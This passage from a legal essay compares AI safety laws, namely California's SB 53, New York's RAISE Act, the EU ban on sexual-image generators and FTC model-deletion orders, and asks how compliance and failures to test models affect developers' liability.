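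AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about them. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes. The definition excludes information that people can find publicly in much the same form without a model.

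Before the developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must therefore assess capabilities, but it largely chooses the method. The law doesn't specify how hard testers must try, or require them to turn the filter off. A developer could write a framework that covers only the filtered product and comply with it fully.

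SB 53 would prohibit that company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose it announces that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, but it has tested the model only with the filter on. If the statement is false, good faith excuses it only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but foolish belief is therefore no defense under SB 53, though it is one under the Ninth Circuit's instruction on willful blindness.

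A filter on the public product also can't deal with every risk the law covers. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of its models.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a developer with an inadequate filter might have had to remove the capability or withhold the model. Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California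 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Sexual images

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

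The ban might seem to require developers to remove the capability, but it doesn't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added it to the AI Act, explains that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. According to the wording quoted by Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider may not market a system in either of two situations:

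- The system is intended to produce the prohibited material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The European Union names data cleaning, refusal training and content filtering among the possible safeguards. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably stop the system from generating the material or make that sufficiently unlikely. No other enacted rule addresses the choice between filtering and removal as directly. A company may sell an image generator that retains the capability, provided the company controls its outputs well enough.

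A provider breaks the ban if the outcome was reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards were missing, even if it never considered the problem. It must also correct any misuse that it observes or that others report to it.

Open-weight image generators are harder to judge. If a user can get the prohibited images just by leaving off a filter, that is hard to call a significant technical modification, though fine-tuning the model on new pictures might count as one. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

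An output filter would not make a tool built for abuse legal. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offense of making, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" to create sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was aimed mainly at people who adapt ordinary image models for this purpose. Under such a law, the tool is illegal even if nobody has used it.

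Lawmakers can be strict about generators specialized in abuse images because these tools, unlike dangerous biological knowledge, have no legitimate use. But an ordinary image model may be able to produce illegal pictures by combining things it learned from lawful ones, so deleting the whole capability could also make it worse at medical illustration and other legitimate work.

Developers can also risk prosecution by testing what their models retain, since creating an abuse image may be a crime even in a test. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorized testers to run such tests. The European Union similarly says its ban shouldn't prevent tests of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defense. A developer that skips a test because it would be illegal isn't willfully blind in any ordinary sense.

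### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models because of how they obtained the training data. The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any models built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

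These orders covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. The FTC didn't have to show that anyone could extract a photo from the weights, as GEMA had to with its songs. An output filter would also have been irrelevant, because the FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or kept the data, not to what the models produced. Deletion stops a company from keeping the benefit of data it had no right to use, which is also what Utsunomiya and colleagues want from copyright remedies.

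The orders are less of a threat to large language models than they may appear. Both were settlements, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could have imposed deletion without the companies' consent, and neither concerned a general-purpose model. Replacing a facial recognition model costs far less than retraining a model on much of the web. A judge asked to order the destruction of a leading chatbot over a small part of its training data would probably look for a milder remedy, as in a copyright case.

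### When not looking is the violation

Where the law requires an evaluation, a regulator has much less to prove than a plaintiff who alleges willful blindness. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer can therefore be fined whether its team forgot to run a required test or a manager canceled it for fear of the result.

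In the biology example, a signatory that tests only the filtered product hasn't done what the safety chapter requires. A signatory that forbids its staff to study the unfiltered model can't produce the required report. California's SB 53 is weaker, because a developer that skips a test violates it mainly if its own framework promised that test.

SB 53 makes it harder for executives to stay ignorant, even when a manager tells engineers to stop sending bad news. A large developer must give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. It also can't retaliate against safety staff for warning the state attorney general of a specific and substantial danger.

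A regulator may fine a developer for failing to evaluate a model, but that failure doesn't prove the developer knew what the model could do. A court that requires proof of knowledge would still need other evidence. The breach is more useful to a plaintiff who only has to show that the developer should have known, since that standard depends on a duty to inquire. The developer could answer that it owed this duty to the regulator and not to the plaintiff.

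The copyright chapter doesn't require anyone to test for memorization, so in the lyrics example, a developer doesn't break it just by banning such research. But the developer might struggle to show that its safeguards are appropriate if nobody at the company knows which songs the model can recite.

A duty to test also doesn't make a company want to know the results. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". An AI developer could likewise file every report on time while choosing tests that are easy to pass. The European code guards against this with its testing standards and outside evaluators. SB 53 relies mostly on publicity, since a developer that used no outside evaluators has to disclose that.

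### What compliance is worth

None of these rules gives a developer general immunity. The table shows what compliance achieves under each and what it leaves open.

| Rule | What compliance achieves | What it leaves open | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, copyright chapter | Helps show that the developer has the required copyright policy | Lawsuits under copyright law | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaching the AI Act |
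| EU code, safety chapter | Helps show compliance with the AI Act, but not conclusively | Claims for damages under national law | The same |
| EU ban on sexual images | Keeps the system lawful under the ban | Criminal prosecution and victims' claims under other laws | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Avoids the state's penalties | All other legal duties and remedies | $1 million per violation |
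| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Avoids the state's penalties | Claims under other laws | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Signing the European code can also help a company facing a fine, because the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. The code's safety chapter also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although that wouldn't bind an American judge.

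Compliance can also be evidence in a negligence case. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts consult them when deciding what a reasonable company would do. They add that a company can follow common practice and still be liable, as the owners of the tugboats without radios were. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the European safety chapter may shape expectations worldwide. American victims of an attack could therefore cite the chapter as evidence that careful developers test their models with the safeguards off.

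The developer could cite the same chapter in its defense. The experts who drafted it accepted output filters as a legitimate safeguard. Their acceptance is good evidence against a claim that only removal would have been reasonable, but much weaker evidence that this particular filter was good enough, especially if the developer's own tests had shown how to defeat it.

Violating a statute can hurt a developer in court more than complying with it helps. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a law and the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to someone the law was meant to protect. Victims could try to use this presumption against a developer that ignored its own safety framework, since SB 53 makes that a violation. The developer would reply that SB 53 is mainly about transparency and that only the attorney general can sue for its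 penalties. The victims would have the better argument if the developer had promised a specific safeguard in its framework but left it out, and an attack had succeeded as a result.
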